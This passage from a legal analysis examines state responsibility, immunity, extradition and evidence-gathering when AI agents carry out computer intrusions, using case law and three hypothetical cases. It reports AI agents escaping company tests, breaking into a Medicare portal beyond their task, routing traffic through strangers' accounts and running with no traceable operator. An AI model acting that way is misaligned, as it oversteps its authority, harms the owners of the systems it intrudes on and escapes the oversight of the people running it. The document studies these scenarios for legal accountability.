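Lawyers disagree about how detailed an instruction must be. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the court required instructions for each operation, not for a group's activities in general. James Crawford, who guided the Articles to completion, thought a state that gave open-ended instructions could still be responsible for acts incidental to the task. The disagreement matters for AI agents because people tend to give them goals instead of steps, and it will matter more as each person runs more agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety each. Nobody running ninety intrusions would supervise each one, so if courts insist on an order for each, a government could avoid responsibility by giving vague instructions.

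Crawford's approach also deals sensibly with an AI agent that goes too far. Suppose a ministry tells a contractor to steal an arms maker's designs, and the contractor's AI agent breaks into the arms maker's accountants to find a password. That intrusion served the mission, so it should count as the state's act. If the contractor had added ransomware to make money for itself, the extortion would not count as the state's act.

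In Case B, no government instructed OpenAI to enter the Medicare portal, so the intrusion was not an act of the United States. In Case C, there is no person whose conduct a court could attribute to a state or anyone else.

### The duty to stop harm, and whether spying is unlawful

A state may still be responsible for failing to stop other people's operations. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers call the effort this requires due diligence.

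Governments disagree about whether the duty applies online. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it does, and the Tallinn Manual takes the same position. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a rule for cyberspace. In 2015, a UN group of government experts listed it only as a voluntary norm.

Even if the duty is binding, it would not help Australia much over the Medicare portal. The duty depends on knowledge, and nothing suggests that American officials knew of the break-in while it was happening. They now know that AI companies' tests sometimes escape, but general awareness of a risk is much weaker than knowledge of a specific danger such as a minefield. The Tallinn experts also limited the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences, and reading some program files probably did not have any. In Case C, due diligence is the only likely basis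 for any state's responsibility. Each of the three countries where the AI agent rented servers might have to take reasonable steps once the victim's government had told it where to look.

Even if a government can prove attribution in Case A, it has no general treaty against peacetime espionage to rely on. The Tallinn experts concluded that spying is not unlawful in itself, although the method can be. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was unlawful on most accounts because it destroyed equipment. Copying a file destroys nothing, so the victim has to argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty.

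British institutions have disagreed about that argument. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that he was not persuaded there was a specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. But in the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), three of the five judges wrote that covertly hacking computers in Britain for a foreign state would be "an exercise of sovereign power in breach of international law". A future victim could cite that remark, but it is unlikely to settle the matter, because the case concerned a British statute and the judges did not examine governments' competing views.

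### Suing a foreign state in the United States

Courts once treated state immunity as nearly absolute. Most now distinguish between sovereign acts, such as policing or spying, and commercial acts that a private person could do, such as buying cement. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a foreign state is immune unless one of the Act's exceptions applies.

The immunity exception that hacking victims have relied on covers claims for money over injury, death or property loss "occurring in the United States" and caused by a foreign state's wrongful act. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017). An Ethiopian-born American in Maryland, who used the name Kidane, opened an email attachment that installed FinSpy, a surveillance program sold only to governments. It recorded what Kidane and his family did on the computer and communicated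 with a server in Ethiopia. The court assumed these facts were true but dismissed the claim.

The court relied on the "entire tort" rule, which requires both the injury and the act that caused it to occur in the United States. The computer was in Maryland, but the intent to spy lay abroad, where the program was also written and the email sent. The court called this a "transnational tort" and noted that Congress had mainly been thinking of traffic accidents when it wrote the exception.

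Kidane's lawyers compared the program to a parcel of anthrax mailed to an American address. EFF (2017), the digital-rights group that helped represent Kidane, asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the program was Ethiopia's "digital agent" and had operated on a computer in Maryland. The court refused. It had already distinguished two older cases in which foreign governments lost their immunity. In one, gunmen allegedly acting for a Taiwanese admiral murdered a man in California, and in the other, Chilean operatives blew up a car in Washington. The court reasoned that each was a complete wrong committed in the United States, regardless of what anyone had done abroad.

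Under this reasoning, the more a government replaces its operatives with software, the safer it is from an American lawsuit. If a foreign ministry sends a burglar to Maryland, he brings the intention to burgle with him, so the whole wrong can happen there. An AI agent can do the same work from a rented server in Virginia, choosing each step as it goes, but it has no intention in the legal sense, so the only intention is that of the people abroad who gave it the task. A claimant would have a stronger case if an officer had launched the AI agent from inside the United States, though the claim would still need an injury or a loss of property that the exception covers.

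Other courts have followed the same approach. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claim against Russia over the theft of its emails. *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in the Age of Transnational Surveillance* (2023) reports that nobody had won an electronic-privacy case against a foreign state. *Hacks Dangerous to Human Life* (Martin, 2021) suggests using the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act, a 2016 statute that removes immunity for some terrorist attacks even if the foreign state acted abroad. The statute requires physical injury or damage in the United States, so it might cover an attack on a hospital's systems but not the copying of its files.

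### Contractors and state-owned companies

A victim who cannot sue the state may be able to sue the company that helped it. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a spyware program that can take over a phone. WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send malicious code to about 1,400 devices. NSO replied that it had been acting for foreign governments and should share their immunity. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2021), because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act limits immunity for entities to foreign states and their agencies or instrumentalities, and a private company that serves governments is neither.

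The trial judge later found that NSO had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million. The judge cut the award to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. A contractor that runs AI agents for a foreign ministry would be in much the same position if an American court had jurisdiction over it.

Silow (2022), in *Amending the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act for Cyber Accountability*, warns that appeals courts were beginning to disagree about immunity for contractors. In *Butters v. Vance* (2000), the Fourth Circuit gave immunity to an American security firm that was following Saudi Arabia's orders. Elliott Broidy, a Republican fundraiser, accused Qatar of having his emails hacked, and his lawsuits show how much the choice of defendant can matter. One appeals court held in 2020 that Qatar was immune, but another refused in 2021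 to extend immunity to American consultants whom Broidy accused of taking part.

In *Halkbank v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which shields foreign states from many lawsuits, does not apply to criminal cases. American prosecutors had charged Halkbank, a bank owned mostly by the Turkish state, with helping Iran evade sanctions. The Court left open whether older, judge-made law might protect the bank, and an appeals court decided in 2024 that it did not, partly because the alleged conduct was commercial. A state-owned company that used an AI agent to steal a competitor's designs would therefore have a weak claim to immunity from prosecution. An intelligence service would have a stronger claim because spying is a sovereign activity, and prosecutors have charged individual officers instead of foreign governments.

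### Britain: the spyware cases

British courts have gone further than American ones in letting hacking victims sue foreign states. Section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978 removes a state's immunity from claims for death, injury, and lost or damaged tangible property if "an act or omission in the United Kingdom" caused the harm.

Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, sued Saudi Arabia in 2019 over the hacking of his phones with Pegasus and an assault in the street. In 2022 a judge rejected the kingdom's claim to immunity. Saudi Arabia appealed, but its appeal lapsed when it failed to provide the money the court required as security for Al-Masarir's costs, and it then stopped taking part. In January 2026 the High Court gave judgment for Al-Masarir (*Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, 2026). His law firm, Leigh Day (2026), reported damages of £3,025,662.83.

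The judgment shows how a private person can tie an intrusion to a state without a confession or a leaked order. The main witness was Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. He had sorted 1,091 servers that relayed Pegasus traffic into 36 groups, each apparently belonging to one government customer. The links in the text messages that Al-Masarir received led to a group that Marczak called Operator KINGDOM. All six publicly known targets of that group were connected with Saudi Arabia. NSO said it sold Pegasus only to governments, and Saudi Arabia had bought it in 2017. The High Court also relied on motive, since no other state had an interest in watching Al-Masarir. Saudi Arabia offered no evidence from anyone directly involved.

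An AI agent would remove some of these clues. Anybody can rent a commercial model or download an open-weight one, so the use of a model does not point to a government as the use of Pegasus did. Servers are also weaker evidence if the AI agent picks them itself, as OpenAI's models did when they relayed traffic through strangers' accounts. A claimant in Case A could still use the choice of targets as evidence, but would depend heavily on the model provider's records of what the operators typed.

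*Shehabi* settled what "an act in the United Kingdom" means. Two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain allege that Bahrain infected their computers with FinSpy, the program used against Kidane, and that they became mentally ill after finding out. Bahrain denies the allegations, but the courts assumed they were true when deciding on immunity. On 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled three to two that the claims could proceed.

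The majority relied on the wording of section 5, which refers to "an act" in Britain, not to every act that led to the injury. The section also doesn't require the foreign official to be in the country, unlike a European treaty that Parliament had in mind when it passed the Act. The majority held that an "act" can involve "non-human agency" and includes acts done by automated or remote means. They compared a bomb planted by a foreign operative with one delivered by a drone controlled from abroad, and thought it would be absurd to give the state immunity only for the drone attack.

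Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that people act where they are, so an official who types a command in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and whatever the computer in London then does is an effect of that act. He found no example of a state denying immunity for a sovereign act by officials who had stayed abroad, and concluded that the majority had put Britain in breach of international law.

Leggatt's distinction is easier to accept for a program that switches on a camera at an official's command than for an AI agent. If an AI agent spends four hours inside a British network, reading files and deciding where to go next, "effect" is a strained term for what it is doing. The majority's approach fits better, but it also assumes that some person is responsible for what the machine does. A state could still argue that its AI agent had gone so far beyond its orders that no act of the state caused the injury.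 Article 7 suggests that this argument should fail if the state's own officials were running the AI agent.

Section 5 of the Act leaves a large gap for espionage victims because it covers only personal injury and tangible property. A dissident with a psychiatric illness can sue under it, but a defence contractor whose designs were copied by a foreign ministry cannot, because the contractor still has the designs and nobody is hurt. The contractor might argue that stealing a competitor's secrets is commercial activity, for which section 3 removes immunity. The state would answer that an intelligence operation is a sovereign act regardless of what is stolen.

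A claimant who wins against a state may still not be paid. By January 2026 Saudi Arabia had not paid the £330,000 in costs the courts had already ordered, and the judge expected that Al-Masarir would have to enforce the judgment abroad. British law generally protects a foreign state's property from seizure unless the state uses it for commercial purposes, and many other countries have similar rules.

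*Shehabi* may influence courts elsewhere. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford expects lawyers in countries with similar legislation, including Australia, to study it closely. The Australian statute likewise refers to an act in Australia and covers only injury and tangible property. Lawfare points out that the European Court of Human Rights, in another context, has located a hack in the country it came from rather than where the victims were, so courts currently differ on where an intrusion takes place.

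### The officials who gave the orders

A prosecutor in Case A would charge people, who may claim functional immunity for their official acts even after leaving office. This immunity belongs to the state, which can waive it. The reasoning is that a state acts only through people, so judging an official for official acts indirectly judges the state. The House of Lords accepted this reasoning in *Jones v Saudi Arabia* (2006), when it stopped British men from suing the Saudi officials they accused of torturing them.

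In criminal cases, acting for a state has not always protected agents who carry out covert operations abroad. In 1985 French intelligence officers sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. France admitted that they had acted on orders and asked New Zealand to release the two it had caught, but New Zealand imprisoned them. In 2011 the High Court in London refused functional immunity to a Mongolian official whom Germany wanted over a kidnapping on German territory.

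The International Law Commission's 2022 draft rules list six crimes for which functional immunity does not apply, including genocide, torture and war crimes. Espionage and hacking are not on the list, but the Commission explains in its commentary that espionage, sabotage, murder and kidnapping attract no functional immunity in the first place when a foreign official commits them on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Commission began a second reading of the draft in 2024, after some governments had objected that even the six listed crimes went beyond existing law.

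The commentary concerns crimes on the victim state's territory, so it leaves open a version of the question that divided the judges in *Shehabi*, which was whether hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain. A defence lawyer would say that an officer who starts an AI agent in Beijing has committed no crime on British soil. A British prosecutor would cite the majority's view that such hacking is an act in Britain. That view concerned civil claims under a statute, so it does not bind a court applying customary law to a criminal charge, though it would probably carry weight.

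Despite this uncertainty, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and twelve Russian ones in 2018, but none of them came to court to claim immunity. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, did stand trial after Belgium extradited him. An Ohio jury convicted him in 2021 of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, an operation he had run largely from China. He received a 20-year sentence and returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

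The hired hackers have a weaker claim to immunity than the officials. Under Article 8, a state may be responsible for the hackers' acts, but that doesn't make them officials, so they may have no functional immunity.

### The dilemma

Victims who prove that a state was behind an intrusion may find that the state is immune, while those who can't prove it may have nobody to sue. Kidane, for example, had good evidence pointing to Ethiopia, and the court assumed the allegation was true, but the claim failed because the defendant was a foreign state acting from abroad. A company that sued a foreign intelligence service in Britain for copying its files would also fail.

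The trap does not apply in every case. Since *Shehabi*, if a foreign state injures someone by hacking a computer in Britain, the victim benefits from proving the state's involvement, because the claim needs a defendant and the state is not immune. Contractors such as NSO can be liable because they are not the state. A prosecutor in Case A need not prove a state link to charge an operator with unauthorised access. Governments can also respond to each other outside court through protests, sanctions or a claim for reparation, which state immunity in national courts does not prevent.

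In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice said that a state claiming immunity for one of its organs accepts responsibility for any wrongful act the organ committed. An accused state that has always denied running the AI agent would therefore have to admit it to protect its officer. Many governments would prefer to let the officer take the risk, particularly if the officer is safely at home.

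The trap hardly arises in Case B, because the defendant is a company and can be sued without proof of a state link. The company might try to claim such a link itself by arguing that it was doing research for its government, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling against NSO suggests that this argument would fail in California. Among the known operators, the UK AI Security Institute is the exception, because it is part of the British government. If its AI agents had copied an Australian company's files, the company would have known whom to blame but would probably have found that Britain was immune.

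Case C falls on the other side of the dilemma because the victim has no defendant. *Mal-Who?* (Schnader, 2019) distinguishes tracing and legal attribution from political attribution, which is a government's decision to blame somebody. Legal attribution needs at least some technical evidence, but political attribution does not have to meet any court's standard, so a minister could accuse a foreign state of launching the AI agent based on intelligence that prosecutors could never use.

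Schnader worries that software acting without human direction could hide its connection to a state. A government might launch an AI agent for that reason, destroy the records and never contact it again. Under Article 4, the launch would remain the state's act however long the agent ran. If a defector produced the order ten years later, the state would be responsible for the theft of the weapons documents, provided the theft broke international law. But the state would still be immune from the contractor's claim in most national courts.

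## Extradition, step by step

Extradition is the procedure by which one country surrenders a suspect or a convicted person to another. Prosecutors may need it after an AI agent's intrusion because the person who launched the agent may be in another country. Doyle's overview for Congress, *Extradition To and From the United States* (2003), likens extradition treaties to contracts. A state must hand over a suspect who meets the treaty's terms, but international law does not generally oblige it to surrender anyone without a treaty.

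### Who a state can surrender

Only human beings can be extradited. The treaty between Australia and the United States, for example, covers "persons found in its territory" whom the other country has charged or convicted. That excludes software, and although a company is a person for many legal purposes, no court can hold it in custody and send it abroad. Prosecutors can charge a foreign company without extradition, and may be able to try it if they can serve it with a summons. But a company with no assets in the prosecuting country could ignore a fine, since courts seldom enforce foreign criminal penalties.

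Convicting a company doesn't make its employees extraditable. Eric Colvin reads Australia's Criminal Code to mean that a company might be guilty because of its poor corporate culture, even if none of its staff were. An Australian court could then fine the company, but there would be nobody to extradite.

A request must also name a suspect, which rules out case C unless the operator turns up.

### A treaty and a serious enough offence

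The United States has extradition treaties with over a hundred countries, but not with China or Russia. Doyle explains that American law allows a person to be surrendered without a treaty only in narrow circumstances, such as when a foreigner has committed a violent crime against Americans abroad. If a Californian engineer's AI agent broke into a ministry in Beijing, China could not have the engineer extradited.

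Older treaties listed the crimes they covered. The first American one, from 1794, covered only murder and forgery, while a 1974 treaty with Denmark listed several dozen crimes, including larceny, fraud and damage to property. A prosecutor relying on a list that predates hacking laws has to present the intrusion as one of the older crimes. Newer treaties usually set a minimum penalty instead. The treaty between Australia and the United States began with a list, but a 1990 protocol replaced it with a rule that the offence must be punishable by more than one year in prison in both countries.

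That rule creates an unexpected problem in hacking cases. The basic American offence of obtaining information through unauthorised access carries a maximum sentence of exactly one year, which is not enough. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. Australia would therefore have to show that the suspect's conduct met the definition of the aggravated offence, or find a more serious crime under state law.

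### Dual criminality when the mental elements differ

In *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), the US Supreme Court held that dual criminality is satisfied if the particular act is criminal in both countries. The crimes need not have the same name or elements.

British judges likewise look at the conduct the request describes. Ian Norris, the former chief executive of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, faced American charges of fixing prices and obstructing the investigation. The House of Lords held in 2008 that price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the relevant time, so he could not be tried for it after extradition. Britain extradited him in 2010 on the obstruction charges.

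An AI offence that requires no intention could cause the same problem. Suppose Australia made it a crime, punishable by five years in prison, to operate an AI agent that enters somebody else's computer, even unintentionally. An engineer in California tests an agent without isolating it properly, and it gets into a hospital's network in Perth. The engineer is guilty under Australian law. But if the extradition request alleges only carelessness, an American judge probably won't find an American crime of carelessly causing a break-in.

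The outcome could change if the engineer had watched the agent enter the hospital's network and let it continue, because the American judge could treat that as intentional access. A prosecutor using a no-intent offence, such as the Australian one, should therefore include any evidence of intention in the extradition request, even though it would be unnecessary at trial.

### Must both laws have existed at the time?

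Legislatures are now considering new offences for harm by AI agents, so the date judges use when comparing the laws of the requesting and requested countries could matter a great deal. The Federal Court of Australia considered which date applies in *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (2026). Daniel Duggan, an Australian citizen and former US Marine Corps pilot, faces US arms export, conspiracy and money laundering charges over training pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012. Prosecutors say the trainees were Chinese military pilots. Duggan denies wrongdoing.

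Duggan argued that the treaty required the conduct to be a crime in both countries when it took place. He pointed out that Australia had introduced two of the offences used to establish dual criminality only in 2018. Justice Stellios rejected the argument on 16 April 2026. The treaty requires dual criminality but sets no date for the comparison. Under Australia's Extradition Act, a magistrate must ask whether the conduct would have been an offence in Australia when the request arrived, which was December 2022.

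The judge noted that the treaty's test is whether an offence "is punishable" in both countries, not whether the suspect's conduct was punishable when it happened. The original treaty also had an express rule about dates for offences committed before it took effect, which suggests that its drafters would have set a date for this test too if they had wanted one. Duggan also relied on the international ban on convicting people of acts that were not crimes at the time. The judge replied that this ban governs how countries apply their own criminal laws, and that the extradition treaty deals with a different subject.

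The ruling could expose AI developers in Australia to extradition for conduct that Australian law allowed at the time. For example, an engineer in Sydney might do something with an AI agent in 2026 that is a crime in the United States but not in Australia. If Australia created a matching offence in 2027 and the American request arrived in 2028, the magistrate would apply the law of 2028.

An offence created in 2027 would not help Australia pursue OpenAI's staff over the Medicare break-in, because they would have to be accused of breaking Australian law as it applied to them in June 2026, and Parliament rarely makes criminal offences retrospective. An Australian judgment also does not bind an American court interpreting the same treaty. British judges have taken a stricter view of dates than Justice Stellios. When Spain sought Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, the House of Lords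 held in 1999 that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it occurred. This excluded most of the torture charges, because Britain had made torture abroad a crime only in 1988.

### Evidence, territory and nationality

Countries require different amounts of evidence before they will surrender someone. In the United States, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the suspect committed the offence, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judge can rely on hearsay, but there must be some evidence for each part of the offence, including the mental element. Australian extradition hearings do not decide guilt or innocence, and Britain does not require the United States to produce a full preliminary case.

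Territory also complicates extradition, because an operator can sit in one country, rent a server in another and break into a computer in a third. Under the treaty between Australia and the United States, if the suspect acted outside the requesting country, extradition depends on whether the requested country would punish an offence committed abroad in similar circumstances. If it would not, its government may still choose to surrender the suspect. Three of the four offences alleged against Duggan took place entirely outside the United States, but the Australian government was advised that the comparable Australian offences also applied to conduct abroad.

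Where the suspect acted can decide a British extradition case. In *El-Khouri v United States* (2025), the UK Supreme Court blocked an extradition for insider dealing because the defendant had acted mainly in Britain, even though the trades concerned American shares. The court held that conduct takes place where a person acts, not where its effects are felt, and British insider-dealing law would not have covered the equivalent conduct abroad. An extradition request for hacking should be more likely to succeed, because the Computer Misuse Act covers people abroad who attack computers in Britain.

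British judges can also refuse extradition if much of the alleged crime took place in Britain and a British trial would be fairer. In 2018 the High Court used this "forum bar" to stop the extradition of Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government agencies from his home in Suffolk. The court also considered the risk to his health. Someone who operates an AI agent from home could make a similar argument about where the crime happened.

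Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Under the treaty text in the Australian Government's *Extradition (United States of America)* (1988), neither Australia nor the United States is bound to surrender its nationals, but either may choose to. American law separately allows the secretary of state to surrender a citizen even when a treaty does not require it. China and Russia do not extradite their citizens, which usually rules out extradition in case A unless the suspect travels abroad.

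State hackers and intelligence officers sometimes travel abroad. *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Montenegro surrendered Amir Barati, an Iranian accused of hacking American universities, companies and government bodies, to the United States. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer convicted of trying to steal jet-engine technology, had gone to Belgium to meet an engineer he thought he was recruiting. If an AI agent could handle such a source, an officer like Xu would have one fewer reason to leave China.

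### Why prosecutors avoid espionage charges

Extradition treaties commonly exclude political offences. The clearest examples are treason, sedition and espionage. Lawyers call these "pure" political offences because they are aimed at a state rather than a private victim. Governments don't want to take sides in another country's political conflicts, and they may be reluctant to help punish spying that their own intelligence services also do. In 1998 a French court refused to extradite David Shayler, a former officer of Britain's security service MI5, because it considered his alleged offence, disclosing official secrets, political.

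Hacking, fraud and trade-secret theft are easier to present as ordinary crimes because they harm identifiable victims and most countries punish them. But a defendant can still argue that the crime was part of a political struggle, or that the government brought the case because of the defendant's opinions.

The American case against Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, included both kinds of charge. Prosecutors first accused him of conspiring to break into a government computer, then added seventeen counts under the Espionage Act over the publication of secret documents. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States has an exception for political offences, but in 2021 a British judge held that Assange could not rely on the exception because Parliament had left it out of the Extradition Act 2003. The judge still refused extradition, on mental-health grounds, but the High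 Court later reversed that decision.

Assange's remaining appeal, which concerned free speech and possible discrimination against him as a foreigner, never reached a final hearing. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act conspiracy charge in an American court in the Pacific, was sentenced to the time he had already served in a British prison, and returned to Australia. His case shows that an espionage charge can withstand challenge in a British extradition court, but the case took five years and ended in a plea deal rather than an extradition.

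Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun to the United States in October 2018, about six months after his arrest. American prosecutors had charged him with conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. Despite its name, economic espionage is closer to theft than to the classic political offence, because the technology in this case belonged to GE Aviation.

US prosecutors avoided espionage charges against Xu Zewei, a Chinese national. Italian police arrested him in Milan on 3 July 2025 at Washington's request, and Italy surrendered him on 25 April 2026. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that Xu worked for a Shanghai company and hacked American universities to steal Covid-19 research. According to the indictment, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security told him which researchers' mailboxes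 to search, and Xu later confirmed that he had obtained their contents.

This would be strong evidence of a state link, but none of the nine counts is an espionage offence. They cover wire fraud, unauthorised access, damage to computers, identity theft and related conspiracies. The wire-fraud counts carry up to 20 years each, so prosecutors could charge ordinary crimes and still seek a long sentence. Xu pleaded not guilty. He says Italian police detained the wrong man, according to *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (Cluley, 2026).

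Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, has not been caught. Greig (2026), in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, reports that the State Department offered the reward in October for information on his whereabouts. Both men were charged in the same indictment, so their different outcomes probably owe more to Xu's holiday in Italy than to the charges.

If investigators identified the people behind the 2025 AI campaign, the Xu Zewei indictment would be a good model for charging them. A prosecutor could charge unauthorised access, using the records of human approvals as evidence, and perhaps wire fraud if stolen credentials or false claims of security testing had helped the group obtain property. Neither charge would require a court to decide whether an AI agent can spy. The country asked to extradite a suspect might still have to consider a claim of functional immunity,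 especially if the suspect was an intelligence officer rather than a contractor.

### Specialty and the final decision

Under the specialty rule, a new charge after surrender needs the surrendering country's consent. In *United States v. Rauscher* (1886), Britain had surrendered a ship's officer to face a charge of murdering a crew member. An American jury instead convicted him of inflicting cruel and unusual punishment on the same man. The Supreme Court held that trying him for the different offence was unlawful.

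Specialty makes the choice of charge in case A harder to change later. If prosecutors obtained a suspect's extradition for hacking, they could not normally add an espionage charge after the suspect arrived. AI agents also make later discoveries more likely, because investigators may find further victims in the logs months after an arrest. If a request covered twelve intrusions and the logs then revealed forty, prosecutors would probably need consent to bring charges over the other twenty-eight.

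Judges usually decide whether the law permits extradition, and a minister, such as the American secretary of state or the Australian attorney-general, makes the final decision. The minister can refuse for political or humanitarian reasons. Gary McKinnon had hacked American military and NASA computers, but in 2012 Britain's home secretary, Theresa May, blocked his extradition because of the risk that he would kill himself. Parliament later made judges responsible for deciding most human-rights objections.

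The process can be slow even when the minister agrees. Australian police arrested Duggan in October 2022, a magistrate found him eligible for surrender in May 2024, and the attorney-general approved the surrender that December. Duggan then brought the challenge that Justice Stellios dismissed. A company could release several generations of AI models in that time, so investigators need to preserve the original model and its records early.

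### Case B: Australia requests an employee

If Australia charged the OpenAI researcher who launched the Medicare AI agent with unauthorised access under section 478.1 and sought their extradition from the United States, most of the steps would be manageable.

| Step | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Treaty | Satisfied |
| Minimum penalty | Satisfied in Australia; disputed in the United States |
| Dual criminality | Satisfied if the request alleges intentional unauthorised access |
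| Evidence | Probably fails |
| Territorial reach | Satisfied, because both countries punish hacking from abroad |
| Nationality | No absolute bar if the researcher is American |
| Political offence | Unlikely to apply |
| Specialty | Limits the Australian trial but does not prevent surrender |
| Final decision | The secretary of state could refuse |

Australia could argue that the case met the penalty rule because OpenAI's research served a commercial purpose. If the researcher was in California, Australia could also cite the state's computer-crime law, which provides up to three years in prison for some knowing violations. American courts often accept state law as the basis for dual criminality.

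The request would probably fail at the evidence stage. Public accounts contain no evidence that the researcher intended to enter the non-public part of the portal or knew that the AI agent was doing so. Probable cause is a low standard, but it still requires some evidence of an essential element like intent or knowledge.

The request would be much stronger if messages showed that the researcher had noticed the intrusion and encouraged it. If Australia already had an offence that did not require intent before the break-in, the evidence would be easier to find, but the request would probably fail on dual criminality.

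Australia would not need extradition if the researcher visited Sydney, because its own police could make the arrest. Prosecutors would still need enough evidence for a conviction, and much of it would be in the United States.

### Getting the logs and model records

Countries use mutual legal assistance to obtain evidence from one another. Unlike extradition, it can concern companies as well as people. In case B, it would have to come before an extradition request. Australia and the United States signed their main mutual assistance treaty on 30 April 1997, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Australia on Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1997). Requests go between the two countries' attorneys-general or the officials they designate.

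For the Medicare break-in, Australia might request records of the researcher's instructions and the AI agent's actions, along with monitoring alerts and staff messages about them. It should also ask which version of the model was running and what tools and permissions it had, because investigators may want to repeat the run under controlled conditions. A repeat might not produce the same behaviour, so it would be weaker evidence than the original log. An American court could order OpenAI to hand over existing records. The researcher could refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but American companies can't refuse to produce their records on that ground.

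The treaty, published by govinfo, lets a government refuse a request that concerns a political offence. A prosecutor who avoids an espionage charge may therefore have a better chance of obtaining evidence as well as the suspect. Requests can take months, so investigators often ask for preservation first, which stops a provider from deleting the records while governments deal with the formal request.

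Australia and the United States also have a faster agreement under the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets approved foreign governments send some orders directly to technology companies. It would be a worse route for case B than the ordinary treaty. The agreement covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum under section 478.1 is two. Australia also cannot use it to target people in the United States or American companies.

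Investigators can request mutual assistance without knowing who the offender is, so in case C they could ask each of the three countries hosting the servers for account records and disk copies.

### What the cybercrime conventions add

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main cybercrime treaty in force. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The convention requires its members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access and to preserve electronic evidence quickly when another member asks. It also makes its offences extraditable under members' existing treaties, which helps when an old treaty lists extraditable crimes but omits hacking.

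Article 24 still requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, generally with a maximum sentence of at least one year in each, and it allows other grounds for refusal. A country that refuses to surrender its own citizen must consider prosecuting that person if the requesting country asks. This could give a victim's government another option in case A, but only if the suspect's country is a party to the treaty, which China and Russia are not.

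The Budapest Convention also requires countries to make companies liable. One of its rules covers a company whose poor supervision made an offence possible, but only if a person acting under the company's authority committed the offence for the company's benefit. Nobody is known to have done that in case B. Countries can choose civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal ones, and the convention does not make companies extraditable.

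A Second Additional Protocol would let authorities in one member country directly ask providers in another for basic information about an account holder. This could help in case C, at least where a hosting company had checked its customer's identity. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, 52 states had signed the protocol by December 2025, but only two had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect.

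The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime has broader political support but is not in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, of the 40 needed for it to enter into force. Australia and the United Kingdom have signed, but the United States has not. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the ratifying countries as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

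Article 37 of the UN convention would provide a basis for extradition between some countries that have no treaty with each other. Azerbaijan has said it will use the convention this way, while Vietnam will do so only with countries that do the same. The suspect's conduct must normally be a crime in both countries. Azerbaijan's reservation limits the offence of unauthorised access to cases where someone breaches security measures to obtain data or has another dishonest or criminal purpose. An AI agent's access through an unprotected interface might therefore not be an extraditable offence there.

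Article 18 requires countries to hold companies liable for taking part in the convention's offences, but lets each country decide whether that liability is criminal, civil or administrative. Vietnam has declared that companies will face criminal liability only where its own criminal code provides for it. Even if the convention were in force, it could not bring OpenAI to Australia as a defendant, and it would not bind the United States.

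The UN Cybercrime Convention does not need a special definition of AI to cover a person who deliberately uses an AI agent for hacking. Its wording is technologically neutral, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) note in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Russia has nevertheless proposed a protocol that covers the criminal use of AI, among many other offences. A shared offence could make dual criminality easier to satisfy, but only between countries that adopted it with compatible mental elements.

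## What can be done when no operator can be found

In case C the authorities have nobody to charge, sue or extradite, but they can still act against the servers the AI agent runs on, the money that pays for them and the model it depends on. Most of the powers below can be used without a named owner. Those that require a court still need evidence of a crime or other legal wrong, so what the missing operator intended can still matter.

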